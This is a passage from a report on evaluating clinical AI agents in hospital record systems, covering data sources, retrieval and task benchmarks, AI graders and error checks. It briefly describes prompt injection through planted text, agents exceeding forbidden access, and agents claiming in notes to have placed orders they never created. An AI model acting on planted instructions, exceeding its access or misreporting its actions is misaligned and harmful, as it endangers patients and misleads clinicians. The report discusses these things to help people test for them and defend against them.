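| How it identifies the patient | Hospital number | Hospital number | Name, birth date, address | Account that the patient linked |
| If it conflicts with another source | Repeat the test | Ask the ward nurse | Ask the patient | Ignore the wearable |
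| If it is down | Stop and page the doctor | Stop and page the doctor | Continue and report the gap | Continue |

The relevant age of data is the time between an event and the agent's use of the data about it. A copy of the drug chart that refreshes every four hours is two hours old on average. An agent using this copy at 02:50 could advise the doctor from a chart that doesn't show that a nurse gave another potassium tablet at 01:30.

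In patient matching, a missed match hides part of a patient's history, and a false match adds someone else's. Suppose a hospital connects six outside systems and each attaches a stranger's record to 0.1% of patients. If these errors are independent, about 300 of every 50,000 patients will have at least one stranger's record. An evaluator should count both kinds of error, because loosening the matching rule reduces missed matches but increases false ones.

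The last row of the table is easy to test in a simulation, where the evaluator can switch off each source in turn and observe what the agent does. The agent must distinguish an empty result from no response, because "no recorded allergies" and "the allergy service did not respond" call for different actions.

### How small failure rates add up

Tasks in PhysicianBench, a benchmark of long EHR tasks, take about 27 tool calls each. If every call succeeds with probability *p* and failures are independent, all 27 succeed with probability *p*²⁷. That is 76% when calls are 99% reliable and 87% when they are 99.5% reliable. For the agent to complete 99% of tasks without a failed call, each call would have to be about 99.96% reliable.

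Retries help a great deal when the software detects that a call has failed. With one retry after every failure, a call that is 99% reliable fails only once in 10,000 times, and 99.7% of tasks run without an unrepaired failure. But some failures are silent. The call returns an outdated or incomplete result with no error message, so nothing prompts the agent to retry.

| Assumption, with each call 99% reliable | Tasks in which all 27 calls succeed |
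|---|---|
| Independent failures, no retries | 76% |
| Independent failures, one retry each | 99.7% |
| The same, but half of all failures are silent | 87% |
| Every failure comes from a shared outage that outlasts the retries | 99% |

A much larger share of tasks succeeds in the outage row than in the first row, although the calls are equally reliable. This is because shared faults concentrate the failures in a few periods instead of scattering them across many tasks. But during those periods, which total about seven hours a month, the agent fails for every patient at once. Retries are little use then, so a hospital needs a backup, such as going back to fixed alerts and phone calls from the laboratory.

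Retrying a write can also cause harm. If the EHR creates an order but its confirmation gets lost, the agent will treat the call as failed and place the order again. Repeating a drug dose may be dangerous, and even an unneeded blood test is a nuisance. Developers can prevent this by giving each order a unique number that stays the same on a retry, so that the EHR can detect and ignore the repeat.

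None of these percentages predicts how many tasks an agent will complete correctly, because an agent can sometimes recover from a failed call by finding the same fact elsewhere. It can also make 27 calls without an error and still retrieve the wrong records.

### Finding the right records

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent's searches separately from its answers. Its 2,931 questions were originally collected from clinicians and are about individual patients in a set of real, de-identified hospital records. The average patient's record contains about 9,000 resources, FHIR's typed units. Written out in full, a record is about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), so the agent has to search for what it needs. About 80% of the questions require no more than two resources, but a few require over 2,000.

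The benchmark uses two measures of retrieval. Recall is the share of the necessary resources that the agent retrieved, and precision is the share of the retrieved resources that were necessary. These are the results for OpenAI's o4-mini model in five set-ups:

| Set-up | Recall | Precision | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, using its own FHIR query | 43% | 46% | 25% |
| One search with a ready-made tool | 58% | 41% | 22% |
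| The same, plus code to analyse the results | 58% | 41% | 33% |
| Repeated searches with the tool | 71% | 33% | 20% |
| Repeated searches, plus code | 68% | 35% | 50% |

The last two agents retrieved the necessary data about equally well, but the one that could write code answered 50% of questions correctly and the other only 20%. A developer who saw only the 20% score might have tried to improve retrieval, when the larger problem was how the agent used the data.

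Retrieving more data did not reliably improve accuracy. Meta's Llama 3.3 model reached 80% recall in the best set-up, compared with 68% for o4-mini, but answered slightly fewer questions correctly (46%). Lee and colleagues also found that when an agent had retrieved everything it needed, its answer was more often correct if it had retrieved less irrelevant material. This is another reason not to judge an agent by the number of data sources it connects to, since each new source can add irrelevant material.

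Three of the published errors show how a search can fail silently:

- Asked how often a patient's ostomy output had been recorded, an agent searched the Procedure resources and answered zero. The 68 entries were stored as Observations.
- Asked when a patient's respiratory rate first fell below 23 that day, an agent searched for the international code and found nothing. The hospital's data used a local code.
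- Asked how many times a doctor had prescribed famotidine, a stomach drug, during a patient's last hospital visit, an agent found the prescriptions but did not follow the link to the drug's name. It answered zero instead of one.

In each case the software ran without an error and the agent reported that there was nothing to find. Repeating the search would give the same result. An agent also cannot treat every empty result as a fault, because the correct answer to about 24% of the benchmark's questions is empty.

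Medication questions were especially difficult. The agent that searched repeatedly without code found only 19% of the medication resources it needed and answered 5% of those questions correctly.

These scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Lee and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025, each limited to 32,000 tokens at a time. Current models are much stronger. A hospital could still use the method on its own data, where local codes and missing links will differ from those in the benchmark.

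### Three records and one anticoagulant

Even when an agent finds every relevant record, the records may conflict. Suppose the man from the potassium case also has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. He is due for a kidney biopsy tomorrow, and the agent must find out whether he takes apixaban, an anticoagulant that reduces the risk of stroke but makes bleeding more likely.

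| Source | Entry | Date | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital medication list | Apixaban, active | 5 months ago | A doctor prescribed it |
| Cardiology note | Stop apixaban because of nosebleeds, review in two weeks | 20 days ago | A doctor decided to stop it |
| Pharmacy record | 30-day supply of apixaban collected | 12 days ago | Somebody picked it up |

The records don't establish whether the patient takes the drug. Two of the three sources, including the most recent, suggest that he does, so a simple rule based on majority or recency would give a confident answer. But the pharmacy may have refilled the old prescription that appears on the hospital's list, in which case both sources reflect one prescription. The date isn't decisive either. He collected the tablets before the planned review, which suggests an automatic refill, but the cardiologist may have restarted the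 drug at the review six days ago, when the patient would already have had a supply at home.

The safer assumption depends on the task. Before a biopsy, it is more dangerous to assume wrongly that the patient has stopped taking apixaban, because he could bleed. When the agent is checking whether he is protected against a stroke, it is more dangerous to assume wrongly that he still takes it. An agent that resolves the conflict once and stores "taking apixaban: yes" could therefore pass an unsafe assumption to later tasks.

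A good agent would first check that all three records belong to the same man. It would then look for a note or prescription from the review. None of the records shows when he last took a tablet, so the agent would ask him or a nurse. It would give the doctor the three entries with their dates, along with the answer, and hold any instructions about the biopsy until she decides. It should not correct the medication list on its own, since that could remove the only sign of the disagreement before anyone has resolved it.

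The agent can do this only if it searches all the relevant types of record. FHIR stores medication supplied by the pharmacy as a MedicationDispense and a report of what the patient takes as a MedicationStatement, both separate from the prescription, which is a MedicationRequest. An agent that searches only for MedicationRequests will find one active prescription and no conflict.

An evaluator can test whether an agent detects conflicting data by planting conflicts in simulated records. Suppose 20 of 100 records contain a conflict, and the agent flags 25 records, including 16 of the 20. It has caught 80% of the conflicts and raised nine false alarms. The evaluator should also check how many of the 16 conflicts the agent passed to a clinician and how many it settled on its own.

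### Google's personal health agent

The largest recent study of an agent that combines several kinds of personal health data is Google's *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature on 21 October. It tested a research prototype with three specialist agents, for data analysis, medical knowledge and health coaching, and a coordinating agent that divides each question among them and combines their work. The data came from a study of 1,165 people who wore Fitbit or Pixel devices, had blood tests and completed questionnaires. Because data access was limited, the "medical records" consisted only of blood test results, so the prototype was not tested on reconciling a full hospital chart.

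In the test most relevant to connected data, the medical knowledge agent wrote health summaries for 30 participants. Five doctors compared them with summaries by the underlying Gemini model, without knowing which system wrote each one.

| Doctors' assessment | Specialist agent | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|
| Linked findings across types of data | 79% | 50% |
| Comprehensive | 96% | 64% |
| Useful or very useful | 65% | 30% |

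The doctors also judged that 83% of the specialist agent's summaries had little or no potential for harm, 15% could cause mild harm and 2% could cause moderate to severe harm.

Heydari and colleagues describe these as percentages of summaries, but they are probably percentages of the doctors' ratings, because 2% of 30 summaries would be less than one. If each of the five doctors rated all 30 summaries, there would be 150 ratings, including about 25 for potential harm, three of them for moderate to severe harm. Those three ratings could concern one, two or three summaries, so 3% to 10% of the summaries had the potential for moderate to severe harm according to at least one doctor. That is too high to send such summaries to patients unchecked, although 30 summaries are too few to estimate a rate of serious harm.

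Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025) described the same agent's safety profile as "highly favorable" in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, an earlier version of the paper. In the Nature version, they give the breakdown and call the potential harms "non-trivial", which is the better description.

The study also tested whether the systems detected missing data. When planning an analysis, Gemini on its own scored 5% on checking whether it had enough data, compared with 67% for the data analysis agent. This check matters more as more data sources are connected, because a person may take off a watch for a week or skip a blood test, and an average calculated from the remaining data can look normal.

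In the summary test, the two systems received the same data, so the results show that the specialist agent used the data better, but not how much any one source contributed. An evaluator could measure that by running the same agent on the same cases with and without a connection to the source. Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes in 200 cases without the pharmacy record. Adding the record corrects 12 of them but introduces four new ones, perhaps through false matches or old prescriptions, leaving 12 in total. The connection is then worthwhile unless the four new mistakes are much more serious than the 12 it corrected.

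### What the agent may read and change

A hospital can only control the access of agents it knows about. On 5 October, *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported a survey of 250 health industry leaders working in security and AI strategy. Of these, 72% said AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department. In the same survey, 28% said their organisations regularly used agents, and another 44% said theirs were testing them.

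The 72% is a share of the leaders surveyed, not the share of agents that lack approval. It also covers "AI tools", so some of these leaders may have been thinking of staff using ordinary chatbots. The survey was done for Imprivata, a digital security company with a commercial interest in the problem. Even so, the figure suggests that many hospitals could not list all the AI systems that handle their patients' data.

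An agent with read-only access can also do harm if it can send messages. Bettelheim describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which an automated meeting assistant joined a call between hospital doctors through a recurring calendar invitation. Without needing access to the EHR, it transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

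Security specialists also worry that an outsider could take control of an agent by planting instructions in text it reads. Filters may catch some of them, but the damage the rest can do depends on the agent's access rights. An agent that uses a doctor's login can open and change everything the doctor can. If the agent has its own account, the hospital can restrict it to particular kinds of data and actions. SMART on FHIR, a common method of authorising health apps, allows permissions such as reading Observations or creating ServiceRequests. The potassium agent needs both permissions, but it doesn't need to read psychiatric notes or send email outside the hospital.

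Access can also expire. Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, proposes credentials that let an agent perform a task only for a specified time. The potassium agent could receive access to one patient's record when the 02:10 result arrives and lose it when the doctor takes over the case. Someone who hijacked the agent at 02:30 could then reach only the records of patients whose cases were open, rather than those of every patient in the hospital.

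Hospitals can check these limits by comparing the permissions an agent holds with those it uses. If an agent has used 12 of its 40 permissions in three months, the hospital should review the other 28 and remove those it doesn't need for rare emergencies. Testers should also ask the agent to do things it has no permission to do, such as opening the chart of a patient on another ward. They should confirm that the EHR itself refuses the request, because an agent may open the chart even if its instructions forbid it.

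## Completing whole clinical tasks: success rates and consistency

An agent with the right permissions and access to every system it needs can still fail to finish a task. It might find a patient's high potassium, reason correctly about it and write in the note that it has ordered an ECG, but never create the order. To catch such failures, evaluators test agents in simulated EHRs, where software can check what each agent changed.

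### How a simulated EHR tests an agent

The evaluator loads a fresh copy of a patient's record onto its own server so that earlier tests can't affect this one. The agent receives a written task and a fixed list of tools. It searches the record, creates orders and writes notes until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. The evaluator's software then queries the server to check what the record now contains.

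In the potassium case, the software might check for a ServiceRequest for a repeat potassium test, created after 02:10 for the right patient. A summary that only mentions the test would not count. The software should also check for unwanted orders. If the agent ordered the repeat test and an unwanted second course of potassium tablets, a check for the expected order alone would still pass the agent.

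No patient is at risk, so the evaluator can let the agent release its own orders and repeat the same task many times, which a hospital could not do on a ward.

### MedAgentBench and single-step tasks

Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) describes MedAgentBench, an early benchmark for completing clinical tasks. It has 300 tasks written by physicians, set in a simulated EHR with 100 patient profiles. Most tasks take a single step, such as looking up one laboratory value or placing one order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the best of the 12 models in the first round, completed 209 of the 300 tasks (69.67%).

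Models have since almost solved this benchmark. Chen, Qi and colleagues reported in *Cura 1T* (July 2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 93.7% of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.3% and GPT-5.5 89.4%. Their own healthcare model, Cura 1T, completed 94.0%. Its lead over Claude means little, because it is only one task in 300 and the team had used benchmark scores to decide which rounds of training to keep.

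Chen and colleagues report that, before the extra training, their model often chose the right clinical action but sent an order that the server rejected because a required field was missing or a code was wrong.

High scores on single steps don't carry over to longer tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 91.3% of the tasks in MedAgentBench but only 6.0% of those in PhysicianBench.

### One PhysicianBench task from start to finish

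*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), released in May, contains 100 long tasks adapted from real electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question and the specialist reviews the chart and replies. The records come from Stanford patients, with identities replaced and some values altered. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks.

The agent has 14 tools. Nine search the record, one writes files, and four create drug orders, requests for tests or referrals, appointments, and messages. No tool cancels or changes an existing order, so the benchmark can't test whether an agent would correctly pause the potassium tablets.

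One task concerns a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, meaning her adrenal glands make too little of the hormone cortisol. She takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day to replace it. She has sent a message reporting fatigue, poor appetite, unstable blood pressure and a fast heart rate. The agent, acting as her endocrinologist, must find the cause of her condition, decide whether her dose is adequate, manage her blood pressure and save a written plan.

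The cause affects the treatment. In primary adrenal insufficiency, the adrenal glands fail, and patients usually also lack aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt balance. This patient has the secondary form, in which the glands don't receive the signal to make cortisol but still make aldosterone.

Liu and colleagues divide the task into six checkpoints and show a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 passed two. The last column gives the results implied by their description of the model's failures.

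| Checkpoint | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the cause, doses, hormone results and vital signs | Hybrid | Failed |
| Recognise the secondary form, and that 15 mg is at the low end of the usual range | AI judge | Failed |
| Propose a specific new dose, with reasons | AI judge | Passed |
| Create a cardiology referral | Code | Failed |
| Plan what to do if she does not improve | AI judge | Passed |
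| Write a complete plan with no unsafe advice | AI judge | Failed |

The benchmark uses three kinds of grader. A code grader queries the server for the expected order. A hybrid grader calculates the correct value from the record, uses a language model to extract the agent's value from its text, and compares the two. An AI judge, another language model, marks reasoning and documentation as pass, partial or fail against a written rubric.

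Claude found most of the relevant data but took a high level of the hormone renin as a sign of the primary form. It therefore recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces aldosterone, a hormone she was not lacking. The drug could have raised her blood pressure and lowered her potassium. The plan also included an urgent cardiology referral that Claude never created. In a real clinic, a colleague reading the plan could reasonably assume that cardiology had already received the request.

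An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, so this run scored zero.

### Success rates and consistency

Liu and colleagues ran 12 models on every task three times and reported three measures:

- Pass@1 is the share of tasks that the agent completes in a single attempt, averaged here over the three runs.
- Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.
- Pass^3 is the share of tasks that the agent completes in all three attempts.

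| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% | 28% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 18% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 37.9% | 18% | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 37.7% | 13% | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 27.9% | 6% | 35.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 26.3% | 5% | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 9.3% | 3% | 30.4 |

Pass@3 is useful when someone can tell which attempt worked, as a programmer can by running the code. A hospital agent usually gets one attempt on a live record, and a doctor would have to check all three plans to pick the best one. Pass@1 and pass^3 are therefore better guides to clinical use.

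The formulas printed in the paper don't reproduce its published figures. With three runs of 100 tasks, for example, the printed formula for pass@3 can give only whole percentages. GPT-5.5's scores do fit together if pass@3 estimates the chance of success in three new attempts from each task's observed success rate. In that case, they imply this breakdown:

| Successful attempts out of three | Number of tasks |
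|---|---|
| Three | 28 |
| Two | 21 |
| One | 13 |
| None | 38 |

On 34 tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, although the patient, the record and the instruction were the same each time. A hospital that saw one success on one of these tasks would have learned little about whether the next attempt would succeed.

The agent succeeded in all three attempts at 28 of the other 66 tasks and failed in all three at the remaining 38. If all the tasks had been equally hard, a 46.3% success rate would have produced about 10 tasks with three successes (0.463³) and 15 with none (0.537³). Much of the risk therefore depends on the task, and a hospital could reduce it by delegating only the kinds of task that the agent completes reliably. Identifying them would take far more than three attempts, because an agent with a 70% chance of completing a task still has a 34% chance of completing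 it three times in a row.

### Where the agents fail

Averaged over the 12 models, clinical reasoning accounted for 50% of failed checkpoints, action for 19%, documentation for 18% and data retrieval for 12%. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck. That may be right, but these shares can't establish it, because they depend on how many checkpoints of each type the benchmark contains. Three of the six checkpoints in the adrenal task test reasoning. If half of the checkpoints across the benchmark did, reasoning would account for half of the failures even if it were no harder than the other skills.

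In a closer analysis of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the team found that most reasoning failures were omissions, such as a missing dose, monitoring plan or safety warning. Wrong conclusions like the one in the adrenal case were rare. The most common action failure, also seen in the cardiology referral, was writing an order in the note without creating it.

GPT-5.5 searched the record more than Claude did and contradicted the record less often. But searching more does not guarantee success. Kimi-K2.6 made slightly more tool calls than GPT-5.5 but completed only 17% of the tasks.

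### Scores for newer models

Developers have released much stronger models since May. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. The PhysicianBench leaderboard still lists the same 12 models as the paper, so 46.3% probably understates what the best agents can now do.

In a related test, the vendor micro1 gave several newer models real pathology reports to work on, with files and web search instead of an EHR. According to micro1's *Realm Pathology Report*, GPT-6 Astra received a penalty in 8.2% of judged cases, compared with 29.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Longer summaries scored only slightly higher but contained more unsupported recommendations.

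The software around the model also affects the score. Liu and colleagues used a minimal program of about 300 lines so that differences in score would reflect the models. In October, *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) reran PhysicianBench and two other benchmarks with eight agents, including some newer ones. Each agent ran with and without a healthcare harness, software that helps the model gather evidence, keep track of its progress and verify its actions. The harness raised pass@3 in 19 of the 24 combinations of agent and benchmark. A hospital should test the complete product it plans to install, because the underlying model's score could overstate or understate how well that product performs.

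### Matching the decisions of real hospital teams

PhysicianBench gives the agent one consultation at a time, whereas *CLINENV* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) follows patients through whole hospital stays. Its benchmark, ClinEnv, divides 3,509 real admissions into stages. At each stage, the model must question four simulated sources (the patient, a nurse, the laboratory and the past records) before it commits to diagnoses, drugs and procedures.

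The benchmark then uses fixed rules to compare the model's decisions with those of the real team, producing an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. The best of seven models scored 0.31. Models did much better at naming the discharge diagnoses (0.51) than at choosing how to manage the patient (0.17), even though the benchmark specified how many decisions of each type to submit.

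The management score measures agreement with the real team's decisions. It probably understates the models' ability, because the team's choice was often not the only good one. Under ClinEnv's rules, a model that starts losartan where the team started lisinopril earns 0.3 points, although doctors often use the two drugs for the same purpose. A model that adjusts a drug's dose where the team switched drugs earns nothing. Some of the team's decisions may also have been mistakes.

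*Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented patients. It builds 1,268 of them from public medical education material, mainly exam-style questions, so the correct diagnoses are known from the start. Physicians who tried to tell the invented charts from real ones were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The best of ten models scored 0.73 at reconstructing patients' lists of medical problems, with severe problems weighted more heavily. That matched the average of seven physicians on a comparable subset, but the best physician scored 0.89. When summarising a chart, the best model missed about half of the clinically relevant findings. The scored tasks require the agent to read charts but not to place orders. The models may have seen some of the source questions in training, since the material is public.

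### Chest pain in the emergency department

The models did well against physicians in a November 2026 benchmark of chest pain, although the comparison has serious weaknesses. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned 9,302 real emergency visits to a Boston hospital into an interactive test. The agent starts with only what staff knew when the patient arrived. It then orders examinations, blood tests and scans one at a time, with the price of each shown, and decides when to name a diagnosis. An AI judge scores its answer against the discharge diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

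Wu and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 400 of the visits. The best on average, Qwen3.8-27B, was right about half the time. In 139 of the visits, the patient had a time-critical condition, such as a heart attack or a blood clot in the lung. Qwen3.8-27B missed 42 of these (30%), while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had a slightly lower average score, missed 34 (24.5%).

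Choosing tests was part of the difficulty, since every model did better when it received all the evidence at once. But in 45% of the failed cases, the same model also failed when given the full record. Often the model had let a single result outweigh everything else, such as a normal troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) that it took to rule out any heart problem.

Four emergency physicians in China worked through 307 of the same cases. Their mean score was 2.70, compared with 3.41 for Qwen3.8-27B, and six of the nine models compared with them scored higher. The physicians missed 33.6% of time-critical conditions and ordered about $613 of tests per case. Qwen3.8-27B missed 24.8% and ordered $105 of tests per case.

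Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models can exceed physicians' accuracy, but their result supports this only for the four physicians they tested in an unfamiliar set-up. The physicians read machine-translated cases from another country's health system, and each received different cases. Their rates of dangerous misses ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%. The researchers also discarded submissions completed in under 30 seconds, so some of the work may have been careless.

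### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

The widest gap between AI and physicians comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO. The system simulates a panel of doctors who keep a list of possible diagnoses and choose cost-effective tests. MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents the results, which appeared in *Science* on 22 October.

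| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials on the hard cases, which makes the comparison fairer than one based on memory alone. But in practice, a generalist would usually call a specialist about such a case. Wu and colleagues point out that published case reports are also unusual, because their authors write them after the answer is known and journals select them for their teaching value.

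The second row is therefore more relevant to everyday care, and the AI still leads there by 33 percentage points. This is strong evidence that AI can work out a diagnosis step by step, but it is no evidence that the same system could enter the right orders in an EHR or manage the patient afterwards.

### Why the scores differ so much

The headline results for AI on clinical tasks mostly measure different things. Read alone, the headlines could suggest that AI completes 94% of clinical tasks, or 46%, or that it diagnoses twice as well as doctors.

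| Test | What the AI must do | What counts as success | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | Usually one step in an EHR | The step is correct | 94.0% |
| PhysicianBench | About 27 tool calls, with orders and a note | Every checkpoint passes | 46.3% |
| ClinEnv | Choose diagnoses and treatment in stages | Agreement with the real team, with partial credit | 0.31 |
| Synthetic Hospital | Read a chart and list the problems | Agreement with the known list, with partial credit | 0.73 |
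| Chest pain | Choose tests and name the cause | The judge gives 4 or 5 | About half correct |
| MAI-DxO | Ask questions, choose tests and name the cause | The diagnosis is correct | 80–83% |

Task length and all-or-nothing scoring can explain a large gap on their own, because small failure rates compound over many steps. PhysicianBench has an average of 6.7 checkpoints per task. If GPT-5.5 passed each checkpoint as often as it completes a MedAgentBench task (89.4%), and the results were independent, it would complete 47% of tasks, close to its actual 46.3%. The same calculation gives 54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it completed only 6%. The longer tasks must have been harder for Gemini in some other way, or it worked badly with the test software.

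Scores would be very different with partial credit. Claude's run on the adrenal task passed two of six checkpoints, so it would score 33% instead of zero. All-or-nothing scoring suits an agent that works alone, but partial credit is more appropriate for a drafting tool when a doctor will fill the gaps. Neither method shows how many failures could have caused harm, which a hospital also needs to know.

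Whether the test requires action also matters. The chest-pain task is complete once the agent names the right diagnosis, but PhysicianBench also requires it to choose a dose, create the orders and document the plan. The gap between diagnosis and management in ClinEnv suggests that these later steps are difficult, even allowing for ClinEnv's strict scoring.

Comparisons with physicians depend on who the physicians were and what resources they could use. PhysicianBench has no physician baseline, so nobody knows whether a doctor would score 95% or 60% under the same rules. Busy doctors also leave out monitoring plans. For a hospital, the most useful comparison would be with its own doctors working as they normally do, when they can call colleagues and see the patient in person.

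### How far to trust an AI grader

Four of the six checkpoints in the adrenal task rely on an AI judge, and all-or-nothing scoring magnifies the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly failed 3% of good answers and its errors were independent, a perfect agent would fail about 11% of tasks with four such checkpoints (1 − 0.97⁴).

The main reason to use an AI judge is that simpler scoring methods are less accurate. Software that counts shared words gives no credit to "NSTEMI" when the reference answer spells out the name of this type of heart attack in full. Wu and colleagues had an emergency physician score 400 of Qwen3.8-27B's diagnoses. The AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the physician's, compared with 0.53 for the best word-matching method.

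An earlier rubric and judge model had been too strict. After the team changed them, the mean bias shrank from −0.32 to −0.03 points on the five-point scale, but the other measures are less reassuring.

| | Physician | Judge before | Judge after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 3.48 | 3.16 | 3.45 |
| Same score as the physician | – | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| Two or more points away | – | 13.5% | 20.3% |
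| Diagnoses counted as correct | 58.5% | 46.0% | 54.8% |
| Dangerous misses | 29.5% | 28.1% | 27.3% |

A mean bias near zero can hide large errors in opposite directions. If the judge scores one diagnosis two points too high and another two points too low, its mean bias is zero even though both scores are wrong. The calibrated judge matched the physician's scores more often, but it was off by at least two points on 81 diagnoses, up from 54 before calibration. It was least reliable on partly correct answers, matching only 9 of the physician's 55 scores of 3. It also counted slightly fewer dangerous misses than before, moving further from the physician's count.

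The calibration has further weaknesses. Wu and colleagues reported the improvement on the same 400 diagnoses they had used to adjust the rubric, so the judge may do worse on new ones. They relied on one physician, and another might have scored differently. All 400 diagnoses came from Qwen3.8-27B, which then ranked first. The new rubric brought that model's scores closer to a physician's, but nobody has checked whether it does the same for the other nine models.

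A better check would use answers from several models, have at least two physicians score them, and set some aside until the rubric was final. Evaluators could also limit the judge's role. Code can check whether a referral exists more reliably than a language model can, and physicians can review every case in which the judge's decision would count a dangerous miss as a pass.

### Accepting more than one good plan

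Even a reliable grader needs a sensible standard to grade against. In their July 2026 PLOS Medicine article, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather propose, much as CHAI does, that benchmarks define an acceptable range of practice instead of one fixed answer. Expert panels would set the range using guidelines, simulated patients and, where appropriate, records of real care, and would update it as the evidence changed. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* makes a similar case but adds that a different answer is acceptable only if the reasoning behind it rests on evidence and is safe for that patient.

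Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather would judge the whole course of a case on three dimensions. These are easy to apply to the potassium agent:

- Action appropriateness is whether it takes sensible steps at the right time. Waiting until morning to order the ECG would fail.
- Process safety is whether it avoids dangerous steps and omissions. An agent that recommended treatment without checking the drug chart would fail even if the treatment turned out to be right.
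- Resource stewardship is whether it avoids unnecessary tests and referrals. Ordering a full set of scans for a high potassium would count against it.

This would be fairer than ClinEnv's comparison with a single team, but it would take a lot of expert time to agree on the limits for every case and keep them up to date. The limits would also have to be precise enough to exclude poor care but wide enough to allow more than one correct answer.

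Developers may also learn to satisfy the benchmark without improving care, a risk that Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather raise themselves. For example, if a rubric gives a point for mentioning follow-up, a developer could train an agent to add the same follow-up sentence to every note. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather expect most medical agents to support clinicians for the foreseeable future, and would set stricter tests for any that carry out clinical work on their own.

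## Automatic error detection and correction

Correcting an agent's mistake can take up to four separate tasks. Suppose the potassium agent misreads the drug chart and orders more potassium tablets when it should have drafted an order to pause them.

- **Detection** means noticing that the order is wrong.
- **Correction** means producing the right output, in this case the drafted pause.
- **Reversal** means cancelling the order that is already in the EHR.
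- **Repair** means dealing with what the order has caused. If a nurse gave a tablet at 02:40, cancelling the order doesn't take the potassium out of the patient's blood. He needs another blood test, the doctor needs to know, and someone has to amend every note that mentions the order.

A vendor's claim that its software "corrects 90% of errors" could refer to any of these. Often it will mean only that the software rewrites most of the drafts it flags.

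### Which actions can be undone

This ranking runs from the easiest action to undo to the hardest.

| Action | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Draft note | Delete it | Nothing, if nobody has read or copied it |
| Blood test ordered but not yet taken | Cancel the order | Nothing |
| Appointment moved | Move it back | The old slot may have gone |
| Signed note | Add a correction | Decisions by people who read the first version |
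| Message to a patient | Send another message | The patient may have acted on the first |
| Prescription sent to a pharmacy | Send a cancellation | The pharmacy may already have filled it |
| Dispensed drug | Call the patient and recover the tablets | Any doses already taken |

An action can move down the table in minutes, so a check's speed matters as well as its accuracy. A nightly audit is good enough for draft notes, but a check on a drug order has to finish before the EHR releases the order, or at least before a nurse or pharmacist acts on it.

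### Four checks and their blind spots

| Check | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Compare an order with dose limits, recorded allergies and required tests | Errors that nobody wrote a rule for, and allergies missing from the record |
| Self-review | The agent rereads its own work | A misreading that it repeats the second time |
| Second-model review | Another model reads the work | Errors that both models tend to make, and anything the reviewer isn't shown |
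| Reading the record back | Software queries the EHR to confirm that an order exists | An order that exists but is wrong |

Software that reads the record back and compares the note with the orders would detect the missing orders that PhysicianBench found. It would not detect the mistaken potassium order, because that order is in the record exactly as the agent wrote it.

### What two checks leave behind

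Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 50 are wrong. One check catches 60% of the errors, or 30. A second check catches half of the remaining 20, which leaves 10.

The second figure is hard to obtain because developers usually test each check on its own. Suppose the first check misses 20 of the 50 errors. If a hospital adds a second check that catches 25 of the 50 when tested alone, anywhere from none to all 20 of the missed errors could remain.

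| Which 25 errors the second check catches | Errors left after both |
|---|---|
| All 25 are among the 30 already caught | 20 |
| 15 are among the 30, and 10 are new | 10 |
| 5 are among the 30, and 20 are new | 0 |

The top row applies when both checks miss the same hard cases. Safety engineers compare layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, where the holes are weaknesses and an accident happens when they line up. The 2026 review *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* applies this comparison to clinical agents.

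Checks also stop correct actions. If each check wrongly stops 2% of the correct actions that reach it, the first stops 19 of the 950 and the second stops another 19. Staff would find 78 stopped actions, of which 40 were wrong. The other 38 are correct actions that were delayed, and a delayed ECG could be serious for a man with a potassium of 6.4.

If the software rewrites the stopped actions itself, it can also turn a correct action into a wrong one. The useful measure is then

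net benefit = errors fixed − errors introduced

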